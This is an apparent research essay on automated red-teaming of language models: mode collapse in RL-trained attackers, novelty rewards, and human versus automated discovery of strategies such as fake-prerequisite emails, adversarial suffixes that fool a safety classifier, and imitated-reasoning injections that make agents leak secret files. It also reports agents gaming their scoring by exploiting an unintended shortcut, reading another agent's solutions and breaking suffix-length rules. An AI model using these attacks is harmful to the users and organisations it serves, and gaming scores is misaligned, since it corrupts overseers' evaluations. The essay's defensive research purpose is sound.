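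The rule works better than waiting for discoveries to stop. Böhme found that the time since the last new path could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within minutes. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest path 31 seconds earlier, although the average wait for the next one was about 15 minutes.

But *f*₁/*n* is unreliable when *n* is small. Three successes of the same kind would give a value of zero and stop the test almost immediately, so the firm should set a minimum number of successes first. *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which uses the estimator to predict unseen solutions to mathematical problems, adds a safety margin. With 95% confidence, the chance of a new kind is at most

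*f*₁/*n* + 4.56 × √(ln 60 / *n*).

With 60 successes the margin is more than 100%, so the bound is useless. A margin of five percentage points would take about 34,000 successes. The bound requires this many because it holds for any distribution of kinds, but dozens of attacks can still give only a weak guarantee.

A cheaper check is to choose a number *m* in advance, collect that many fresh successes and see whether any is of a new kind. If none is, the chance that the next success is of a new kind is below about 3/*m*, with 95% confidence. Setting 3/*m* equal to *c*/*v* gives about 30 successes for the people and 430 for the model, at a cost of roughly $3,000 in either case. The check always costs about three times the value of one new kind, so the firm should pay for it only if it needs evidence to justify stopping. Repeating the check after a failure gives it another chance to pass by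 luck.

The rule is for deciding when to stop using one attacker on one version of the target, with one set of labels. It doesn't account for strategies outside that attacker's range. When the model's rate falls to one new kind in 600, the firm might reasonably spend its next $4,200 on a different attacker. The value *v* should also vary by weakness, because a rare strategy that leaks the whole payroll file may justify far more testing than one that reveals a meeting time.

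There may be no fixed total number of kinds to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that the supply of undiscovered software weaknesses is effectively unlimited. If the same is true of attacks on AI systems, Chao1 and capture–recapture estimate only how many kinds the teams could easily find. The chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is still meaningful, since it doesn't depend on a finite total. Spring recommends putting more effort into distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack. For the office assistant, that could mean requiring a person to approve any email with the payroll file attached, whichever attack strategy produced it.

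## Why automated attackers repeat themselves

In November 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work, and it published research intended to fix this. In experiments published in November 2026, trained attackers still narrowed to a few strategies that already earned reward. This narrowing is called mode collapse.

People also reuse templates, as participants in the Arena did, usually because it saves time or wins prizes. In a trained attacker, repetition can result directly from how the training procedure calculates rewards.

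### How a reward for success removes strategies

Many attackers now train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks for each test case, and a judge gives each success a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The training procedure then calculates an advantage for each attack:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group.

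Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely. If every attack in the group succeeds or every attack fails, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect.

Suppose an untrained attacker sends the office assistant 16 emails, and only one, which uses a false prerequisite, gets the payroll file. The average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of +3.87 and each failure has −0.26. The update makes the attacker much more likely to use the false prerequisite again and slightly less likely to try anything else, including an email from a fake auditor that might have worked with better wording.

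Suppose that later in training the attacker uses each of these two strategies in eight of its 16 emails. The average reward is now 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48.

| Strategy | Successes | Failures | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False prerequisite | 4, at +1.29 each | 4, at −0.77 each | +0.26 |
| Fake auditor | 2, at +1.29 each | 6, at −0.77 each | −0.26 |

A success with the fake auditor attack gets the same reward as a fourth success with the false prerequisite attack, although it reveals a second weakness. The fake auditor attack works a quarter of the time, but training makes it rarer because it fails more often than the false prerequisite attack.

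Repeated small updates can lead an attacker to use one strategy almost exclusively. If an attacker starts out equally likely to choose the false prerequisite or the fake auditor, and each update multiplies the odds of choosing the false prerequisite by 1.3, it will choose the false prerequisite 93% of the time after ten updates and 99.5% after 20. Its success rate rises from 37.5% to 48% after ten updates and to just under 50% after 20. The last ten updates add less than two percentage points of success but reduce use of the fake auditor from 7% to 0.5%.

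The lost strategy of posing as an auditor is unlikely to return, because training can't reward an attack that the model doesn't write, and only about 8% of 16-email groups now include a fake auditor. If the developer then repairs the assistant so that false prerequisites fail, the attacker will succeed in about 0.1% of attempts. Before those 20 updates, it would have succeeded against the repaired assistant in 12.5%.

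Even when two strategies are equally successful, training can come to favor one of them. One will succeed more often in some groups by chance, and a reward for success alone does not restore the balance.

### Three runs of the same experiment

Tava tested whether variety falls in practice, repeating a result from Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues' *Learning to attack and defend* (2026). The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and only successful attacks earned a reward. After every two attacker updates, the target trained to refuse some of the attacks that had worked.

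After every update, Tava also had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests, and used these to calculate Attack Diversity Retention, which starts at 1. The table gives the results after 24 attacker updates. The success rates show how often the first attack on each request succeeded against the original target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Diversity Retention | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
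| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 times its starting value after one update in Run 1 and 1.66 times after two updates in Run 2. It may have risen at first because training had to move the attacker away from attacks that almost always failed. None of the checks after 8 or 16 updates met Tava's criterion for a loss of diversity.

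The attacks narrowed mostly towards hypothetical framing, which presents a harmful request as fiction or a thought experiment. None of the untrained attacker's 20 successes used it, but it accounted for 63% of successes in the last three updates. At the end, it made up 79% of successes in Run 1 but only 32% in Run 3, where three other attack families were also common. Run 3 still lost about as much variety as the other runs, so attacks can become more alike even when an attacker still uses several families.

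Some of the apparent loss arises because the trained attackers wrote longer messages. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the retained share rose to between 0.68 and 0.72.

All three runs used the same small models and the same 26 requests, so their agreement is weak evidence about other systems or requests. Nobody labelled the strategies by hand. Tava also chose to stop, partly because of the budget, after seeing that variety had clearly fallen below the threshold in all three runs. Variety moved up and down during training (in Run 1 it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates), so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss. The experiment is good evidence that variety fell in this set-up, but the size of the fall is less certain.

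### Where the narrowing starts

Attackers could be using fewer strategies because the target learns to refuse more attacks, leaving fewer strategies that work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by running the experiment once with a target that learned, once with a frozen target, and once with a target that learned and an attacker trained at half the usual learning rate.

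| | Learning target | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed its range of attacks sooner against the frozen target, so mode collapse can't depend on the target learning. The target's learning seems to have delayed the collapse. The lower learning rate also delayed it, but it slowed the attacker's improvement too, so it is a poor remedy.

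The evidence suggests that automated attackers repeat themselves because they are rewarded for success. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks, so training that makes successful attacks more likely should also narrow the range of attacks. An attack was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded than if that match had failed, so the attacker could do well by making attacks similar to those that had just worked.

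By the end of the run with a learning target, between 83% and 88% of the training attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The others had a negative average advantage for several updates late in training because they succeeded less often than the group average. The fake auditor strategy sometimes worked too, but its average advantage was negative for the same reason.

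The attacker also applied the same pattern to different requests. After training, its attacks on different requests were more similar in meaning than its attacks on a single request had been before training.

Tava ruled out sampling as the cause of the narrowing. Each update used a random sample of up to 512 attacks, but these samples were about as varied as the sets they came from.

But the experiment never changed the reward, so it can't prove that rewarding only success caused the collapse. Tava also didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the three earlier runs, families that were overrepresented among successes didn't reliably become more common in the next round (correlations between −0.01 and 0.15). Each version was also run only once, and two versions with identical settings for the first two updates already differed noticeably in variety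 by then. The explanation is plausible and fits most of the evidence, but a run with a different reward would be a much better test.

### A larger collection that didn't help

Repetition matters most when a developer uses successful attacks to train the target. He et al. tested this with two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 simulated tasks for AI agents. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

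The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning. They trained two more copies by imitation, in which the model learns to act on infected data as it had acted on clean data. They repeated this with Llama-8B. They then attacked every copy on 40 new tasks, using one fixed attack and two automated searches that had not appeared in training. The table gives the share of tasks hijacked by whichever of the three methods did best.

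| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

The model trained on PISmith's attacks did worse in three of the four set-ups. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the two results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The other three gaps are one or two tasks each.

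The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend. He and colleagues chose them because simple attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B on each one, so the rates don't apply to ordinary tasks.

On Llama-8B, PISmith's collection was only slightly larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks against 1,671), so those two set-ups are a weak test of whether size helps. Of the two Qwen3-4B copies trained by reinforcement learning, the one trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 55% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61% for the other. An agent that completes fewer tasks may be slightly harder to hijack, which could account for some of the gap.

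PISmith's 2,850 extra attacks brought little or no benefit on Qwen3-4B. This is evidence that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of a collection's value, but it doesn't establish that a larger collection makes a target weaker.

To find out why, He and colleagues used the Explainability Score to track how well each attacker's growing collection of successful attacks covered a family of attacks that neither attacker had seen. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first 50 of 250 updates. Both attackers kept adding successful attacks without covering much more of the unseen family. The researchers acknowledge that narrow coverage may not be the only reason for the weak training results.

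### Why rewards for new wording failed

The developers of both attackers tried to prevent repetition. PISmith's training includes a bonus for choosing each word or part of a word less predictably. But a model can vary its synonyms unpredictably and still produce the same false story every time. The bonus also shrinks once the average reward passes a threshold, so training encourages less exploration once the attacker finds something that works.

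RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding attacks that shared few word sequences or had distant embeddings, but the attacker could earn this reward by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

A bonus for unusual wording gives an attacker a reason to reword its attacks but no new reason to change its strategy. Suppose a successful attack earns a reward of 1, the false prerequisite works 50% of the time and the fake auditor 25%, and unusual wording earns a bonus of 0.2. The average reward is then 0.7 for a reworded false prerequisite and 0.45 for a reworded fake auditor. The gap is 0.25, the same as without the bonus.

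Tava found similar evidence in a different attacker. Attacks on the same request shared very few three-word sequences early and late in training, and this overlap barely changed even in the run where embedding distance fell by 45%. Rewarding the attacker for avoiding shared word sequences would therefore have corrected almost nothing.

### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE adds a reward for strategies that the attacker hasn't already used. It compares each successful attack with a dictionary of earlier strategies and calculates

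novelty reward = success × (1 − Explainability Score),

where success is 1 or 0. An attack that known strategies fully explain earns nothing extra, and a failed attack earns nothing however unusual it is. This avoids rewarding the new but ineffective attacks that OpenAI described in 2024.

Suppose the attacker writes six attacks. Three succeed with familiar strategies, one succeeds with a new strategy, and two fail. PIPETTE calculates separate advantages for success and novelty, then gives novelty half the weight of success:

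new success: 0.71 + 0.5 × 2.24 = 1.83

familiar success: 0.71 + 0.5 × (−0.45) = 0.48.

The new success now counts almost four times as much as a familiar one. But if only one attack in the group earns any novelty reward, it receives the same advantage of 2.24 whether it is completely new or only slightly unusual. A grader that rewards slight novelty could therefore lead the attacker to make small variations on an old strategy.

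The dictionary also has to change during training. If it stayed fixed, the attacker could find one strategy that wasn't in it and repeat that strategy indefinitely. If it covered only recent attacks, the attacker could return to earlier strategies. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 updates, keeping the old strategies and adding attacks that those strategies explain poorly.

In the same four set-ups, targets trained on PIPETTE's attacks were the hardest to hijack. Their hijack rates were 20% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for Llama-8B after reinforcement learning, and 2.5% and 5% after imitation. PIPETTE's more varied attacks also succeeded on more training tasks than either rival's. Against Llama-8B, they succeeded on 41% of tasks, compared with 27% for PISmith's.

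PIPETTE's Explainability Scores also rose, to about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-8B. These scores are weaker evidence, because the same kind of score guided the attacker's training and hasn't been checked against human judgement. PIPETTE's attacker also practised on 12 tasks in each update, while the other two attackers practised on four, so some of its variety may have come from seeing more tasks.

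The method needs two extra language models during training, one to describe the strategy in each successful attack and another to grade how familiar that strategy is. The grader has 14 billion parameters, more than either of the two targets in these set-ups. Against Qwen3-4B, the two models had to process more than 8,000 successful attacks. The deployed agent doesn't need either model.

PIPETTE also ran only once against each original target, before the target's training began, so it could have missed weaknesses that appeared only afterward. A second round might be difficult, because an attacker that almost never succeeds has few rewards to learn from.

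### Supplying variety from outside

Variety can also come from the goals an attacker receives. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming With Auto-Generated Rewards and Multi-Step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI had a large language model suggest goals, such as different kinds of illicit advice, and trained a separate attacker to achieve them. They rewarded the attacker for achieving the specific goal and added a bonus for differing from earlier attempts.

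OpenAI says this produced more varied attacks that still worked, but its announcement gives no figures. The approach requires a way to judge each new goal. The attacker can also achieve many different goals with the same strategy, so the bonus will help only if it measures differences in strategy.

Padmakumar and colleagues found that their attacker often used the examples and disguises that a larger model had supplied, which made its attacks more varied. In earlier trials with a single goal and a simple program as the judge, the attacks were less complex and more often exploited the scoring. The drawback is that the attacker relies on the disguises the larger model can produce.

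In these experiments, the more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks, so training for success doesn't always reduce variety to the same extent. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewarding diversity directly. This made some runs collapse, but in others it improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals. An evaluator who uses such a reward should expect to do several runs and discard some of them.

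### Keeping an archive

An archive keeps the best attack in each of many categories. An attack that uses a false prerequisite can replace only a weaker attack of the same kind, so it can't displace the one that uses a fake auditor. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) is a well-known example, and the automated search by Nasr and colleagues keeps a similar grid of candidates.

He and colleagues used that search to test their finished defence and compared the search with TAP, which discards low-scoring candidates. Against an undefended GPT-OSS-20B, the search with the grid succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 hard tasks and TAP on 50%. The difference is consistent with an archive being useful, but the methods differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't measure how many strategies each one found.

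The main drawback of the search is the number of attempts it needs. It could use up to 248 per task, so running it on all 560 training tasks could take nearly 139,000, compared with the 18,000 that PIPETTE's attacker made during training. This kind of search is impractical for building a large training set, according to He and colleagues, although a firm could probably use it to test a few important tasks. People or a model must also define the archive's categories, and an archive with poor categories could preserve many versions of one strategy.

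### Saving earlier attackers

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to save copies of the attacker during training instead of using only the final one. In the run with a learning target, Tava found that after 12 updates the attacker could break 96% of the test requests within eight attempts and kept 89% of its original variety. Twelve more updates raised the success rate to 100% but reduced variety to 55% of the original.

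The right time to save a copy of the attacker depends on the run. Against the frozen target, the attacker had lost half its variety after 12 updates. The evaluator therefore needs to measure variety throughout training, by generating and comparing extra attacks after each update or every few updates.

### Training against many targets

Wallace and colleagues say that training GPT-Red against many targets instead of one reduced mode collapse. Their evidence is qualitative, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was or whether the attacks differed in strategy or only in wording.

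Training an attacker against many models doesn't guarantee that it will learn many strategies. Suppose the false prerequisite works 40% of the time on each of three models. Each model also has its own weakness, which a specialised strategy can exploit 60% of the time, but that strategy never works on the other two models. If the attacker can't tell which model it faces, each specialised strategy succeeds only 20% of the time on average, so training will favour the false prerequisite. If the attacker can query the target first, as GPT-Red can, it could learn to recognise each model and keep all three specialised strategies.

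This remedy can be expensive because the evaluator has to run every target throughout training. OpenAI already had many earlier models, but a small firm may have only one assistant and would need others similar enough for the attacks to transfer. The best test would be to train the same attacker twice with the same computing budget, once against a single target and once against many, then compare how many strategies each version finds on a target used in neither training run.

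## What each side finds that the other misses

An automated attacker could keep using many strategies and still find nothing people hadn't already thought of, so an evaluator has to assess how new the successful attacks are to judge what people and models each contribute.

### Four grades of novelty

An attack can be new in its wording, in how it combines known strategies, in its strategy, or in the place or goal it attacks. The table gives an example of each from the office assistant.

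| What is new | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The false prerequisite as a friendly reminder instead of a system notice | A repair that stops the old version also stops this one |
| Combination | A fake auditor whose email contains a false prerequisite | It works where each part fails alone, and repairing either part should stop it |
| Strategy | A request spread over several emails, none of them suspicious | It still works after repairs for every strategy on the list |
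| Place or goal | A shared calendar instead of an email, or a diverted payment instead of a leaked file | The tests didn't include that way in or that kind of harm |

These grades don't measure danger. A reworded attack that leaks the payroll file does more harm than an original one that fails, and an old strategy can work better in a new setting. In the Arena, 16.2% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen, compared with 8.9% when it used ordinary software tools. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the three most successful strategies each for tool use, coding and computer use, and only one strategy appeared in more than one ranking. So if the firm connects its assistant to a calendar, it should test the old strategies again there.

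Novelty also depends on what the evaluator compares an attack with. A firm mainly needs to know whether an attack is missing from its own list. Whether models can invent strategies is harder to determine, because a strategy that is new to the firm may be known elsewhere and may have appeared in the model's training data.

Most of the automated attacks described so far belong to the lower grades. The questions that Gopher wrote for Perez and colleagues contained new phrases, and the bandit that Zymet and colleagues built combined tactics that people had already collected. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine applied a familiar strategy, false authority, to an unusual target, but people had chosen the target and the goals.

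### An agent that wrote attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could improve on attack algorithms designed by people. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 existing algorithms and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. Like AHA, the agent worked in a loop based on Karpathy's *autoresearch*, writing an algorithm, testing it, reading the result and writing another.

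The agent didn't write the attacks itself. Each algorithm searches for a suffix, a short string of words or word fragments that makes a model produce a chosen output when added to the input. The suffix needn't make sense to a reader. The search tries to reduce the loss,

loss = −[log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ)],

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the pieces of the chosen output, and each *p* is the probability that the model produces that piece after the input, the suffix and the earlier pieces. The loss falls as the chosen output becomes more likely. The agent's algorithms need access to the model's internal calculations, so a stranger who could only email the office assistant couldn't run them on it.

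The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. With the best existing algorithm, the model classified 47.5% of these queries as safe. The agent's best algorithms from two independent runs raised this to 75% and 80%. Each of these two figures is the best result among about 100 versions, so both may be slightly too high, but the gap is large and appeared in both runs.

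For the second test, the agent developed attack algorithms on three smaller models, with the goal of making them produce random strings. The researchers then used the best of these algorithms in a prompt injection attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. It succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, while the best existing algorithm succeeded on 82%. The attack only had to make the model output one fixed word, which is much simpler than getting an agent to find and send a file.

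The agent's gain came from more than better settings. Panfilov and colleagues used a standard optimisation program to tune 25 of the existing algorithms, with 100 trials for each. The agent beat the best of these tuned results by its sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower.

Even so, Panfilov and colleagues report seeing no fundamentally new algorithms. Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods, and most of the agent's versions only changed the settings of an earlier one. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stuck search, such as randomly changing part of the suffix after a long period without progress. One of them, iterated local search, was new only to this kind of attack and had appeared in a 2003 handbook of optimisation methods. *Claudini* is therefore good evidence that models can find powerful new combinations, but weak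 evidence that they find new strategies.

The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues started two agents with either the full library or a single algorithm. The table gives the lowest loss each agent reached on its development task.

| Agent | Starting with one algorithm | Starting with all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
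| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Both agents had internet access in the runs that started with one algorithm. Claude found another published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the algorithm it already had.

### Whether the scaffold was to blame

Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their scaffold made new ideas rare, because the agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything about an idea. A human researcher might test one part of an idea, look at where the search stalls, and examine the failures before deciding whether to continue. A new idea may need that kind of work before it can compete with an old one that people have refined for years.

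The agent's record fits this explanation. In the random-string experiment, at least four changes to the structure of an algorithm scored badly on their first test, and the agent never tried other settings for them. It tried 46 further settings for the combination that eventually won. Some of the abandoned ideas might have improved with more tuning, though others were probably bad.

But Panfilov and colleagues didn't test the same agents in a scaffold that allowed smaller experiments, so their explanation remains a guess. The score also rewarded a low loss and gave no credit for originality. There may also have been few good ideas left to find, since people had already published more than 30 algorithms for this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, the two most successful agents, independently arrived at the same idea, which may be the best solution that this kind of search can easily find.

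### Imitating the target's reasoning

GPT-Red provides better evidence that an automated attacker can find a new strategy. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and they normally rely on that reasoning. GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates this reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. Wallace and colleagues report that the strategy was new when GPT-Red discovered it and that it works reliably against a wide range of models.

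Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) independently described the same kind of attack in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* and investigated why it works. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of these when the request was plain or used a standard jailbreak. With imitated reasoning, the average success rate was about 60%, ranging from 17% to more than 80% across models.

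The content of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when a language model rewrote the false reasoning in a different style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The targets seem to have relied mainly on style to determine where the text came from.

To check this, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to estimate from a model's internal state whether it was treating a passage as its own reasoning, the user's words or a tool's output. On average, the false reasoning scored 79% for resembling the model's own reasoning, while the real reasoning scored 68%. Attacks with the lowest scores succeeded 9% of the time, and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. The classifiers worked only on open-weight models, so the explanation is less certain for closed ones.

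The attack also worked on agents. Most of the models sent out a secret file in at most 2% of attempts when a web page contained a hidden command to do so. Adding imitated reasoning to the command raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. Models that resisted the plain command still failed, so this counts as a new strategy by the repair test. But Ye and colleagues argue that other injections, including those that pretend to come from the user, exploit the same confusion about who is speaking. If an evaluator's list already had an entry for imitating a trusted source, the attack would look more like a variant.

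GPT-Red may not have been the first to find the false-reasoning strategy. Participants in the 2025 Arena used it in 13,878 attempts, with more success than any other strategy on the organisers' list. Most models in that contest ran with their reasoning switched off, so Dziemian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the strategy would work on models that reason. Wallace and colleagues don't say when GPT-Red discovered it. They describe the discovery as independent, although OpenAI received the Arena attacks on its own models. If it was independent, an automated attacker can find such a strategy without copying it. But people had not missed this strategy.

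### Whether automated attacks cover the human ones

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted every replayed human attack from the 2025 Arena except the misgraded case mentioned earlier. If GPT-Red had missed an important kind of attack that people use, GPT-5.6 might still have been vulnerable to it.

This is some evidence that GPT-Red's attacks cover the recorded human ones. But GPT-5.6 also had other safety training, and Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. It is therefore unclear how much of the resistance came from training on those attacks.

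Replaying old attacks, like running any fixed test, is much weaker than having people make new attempts and adapt when they fail. Chance also affects the results, since many Arena attacks failed when retried against the model they had originally broken.

The choice of recorded attacks can also make a model look stronger than it is. Most of the attacks in the Arena's test set came from less robust models, which helps explain why Claude Opus 4.5 resisted nearly all of them. People who could adapt their attacks had broken it in about a third of the scenarios, so an evaluator who saw only the replay would badly underestimate what people could do.

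Ye and colleagues suggest why resistance to old attacks might not carry over to new ones. A model can ignore a command because it detects that the text is from an untrusted source, or because the command resembles attacks in its training. Only detecting the source should protect it from attacks unlike those in its training. They conclude that current defences rely on memorised patterns, but they didn't test GPT-5.6, and a perfect score on old attacks can't show which kind of protection it has.

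GPT-5.6 did worse in OpenAI's other tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks or types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training. It resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks in those tests. Wallace and colleagues warn that grading errors and ambiguous cases affect all these results. Still, GPT-Red's attacks probably exposed weaknesses in GPT-5.6 that the recorded human attacks didn't.

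The Arena's records don't contain every attack people can devise, either. Each participant could put an attack in only one place, and the agent had a single turn to respond. Mao and colleagues found that harm split across several steps was the second-largest of AHA's eight families, with 23 of its 117 concepts. In one example, a series of harmless-looking edits removed a security check. Arena participants had little chance to build such an attack over several exchanges, so if the records lacked one, that wouldn't show that people had failed to think of it.

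### The case for human range

People can question the goal and scope of the test. Someone hired to steal the payroll file from the office assistant might point out that a diverted payment would do more damage, or that the assistant also reads a calendar that anyone can edit. Microsoft's red team looked beyond the model in this way when it found the outdated video component.

People may also understand social situations better, knowing, for example, that staff expect payroll requests at the end of the month. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped build Dreadnode's automated attacker, told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at attacks that depend heavily on social context. He said they are also better at finding new chains of weaknesses and at working on "emerging attack surfaces where there is limited prior attack history".

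Dheekonda's view is somewhat credible because he has little reason to undersell his own tool. But nobody had formally compared the tool with human experts, so his view is still one developer's judgement. People can also miss things when they are free to choose any threat, as the Mechanical Turk workers did when they overlooked the models' ability with code. The case for human range is stronger for skilled people who know the system than for people in general.

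### Limits in the task

Automated attackers may seem narrow because their developers give them narrow tasks. OpenAI set GPT-Red's goals and usually chose where its attacks would go. When OpenAI chose the location, GPT-Red could not have discovered whether a shared calendar was an easier way in than an email, however capable it was.

*Claudini* gives direct evidence that models find methods nobody listed. In the random-string experiment, GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could start the search with the answer already in the input. This was allowed but unintended, and it gave a very low loss without a better algorithm. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop and left the result out of their main comparison. In another run, GPT-5.5 found a Claude agent using the same computers, looked at its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers restarted that run from an earlier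 point.

Both cases involved ways to get a better score inside a computer system that the agent could inspect. But much of what matters for finding a weak point in an office, such as who trusts whom, may not appear in any file. The two cases show that a model can look beyond its instructions, but not that it understands how an office works.

Removing all the limits wouldn't settle the question, because the attacker could then succeed by changing things no real adversary controls. A fairer test would separate proposing an attack from carrying it out. The evaluator could ask several people and several models to propose threats, ways in and goals, using the same description of the office and equal time or money. Security staff who didn't know who wrote each proposal would remove any that a real outsider couldn't attempt, and the evaluator would test the rest. If the models proposed most of what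 the people did, the task had probably been limiting them. If they still missed the calendar or the end of the month when free to suggest anything, the limit was probably in the models.

### A division of labour to test

Evaluators can combine human-designed and model-generated attacks before they know what each misses. People could supply the threats and a few seed strategies, models could vary and combine them, and people could then examine any successful attack that fits no known label. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

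There is good evidence that models benefit from seed strategies. Both agents in *Claudini* did far better with a library of human methods, although that experiment involved search algorithms rather than emails or conversations. Ye and colleagues supplied the idea of imitating reasoning and had a language model write the text for each request. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red follows examples and general guidance well, but give no figures. The evidence that people should choose the threats is weaker and consists mostly of practical experience and opinions like Dheekonda's.

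Seeds can also narrow a search by drawing the model towards what people already know. The evaluator should therefore run some searches without seeds to see what the model finds alone. This would also make the overlap between the human and automated attacks more useful for estimating what both had missed.

The best-supported case is for letting models vary and combine strategies, mainly because the combinations in *Claudini* beat algorithms that the researchers had carefully tuned. Mao and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they gave an agent two related explanations of a target's weaknesses and asked for one attack in which each supported the other. This produced eight more successes than using one explanation at a time in 180 cases on AgentHazard and 12 more in 196 on DTap, but four fewer in 56 on AgentDyn. On AgentHazard and DTap, it also did better than placing two separate attacks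 side by side, so the improvement required more than copying. All these tests used the same MiniMax model as the target, and the differences are small.

None of these studies tested whether people who examine unlabelled attacks find new strategies among them. There is better evidence that human inspection catches mistakes. People found the grading error in OpenAI's replay, and Panfilov and colleagues found that one of their agents had started to exploit the scoring, for example by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed. Many unlabelled attacks will probably turn out to be scoring errors of this kind. Help Net Security expects human work to shift towards deciding which of several hundred automated findings are real risks.

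People should also check some of the labeled attacks, because a program may put a new strategy in a familiar category. Suppose an automated attacker produces 600 successful attacks, and the program gives 570 of them a known label. If 11 of the 570 are really new, a random sample of 30 has only about a 45% chance of including at least one of the 11. A sample of 150 raises this to about 97%. Reading 150 attacks is a lot of work for a small firm, but much less than reading all 600.

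An evaluator could compare a combined team of people and models with people and models working separately on the same total budget. Both groups would attack a target that nobody had seen before, and the evaluator would count the distinct strategies, entry points and goals each group found, ignoring changes of wording. If the combined team found no more than the separate teams' pooled results, the benefit would come from having two kinds of attacker, and the firm could let them work apart.
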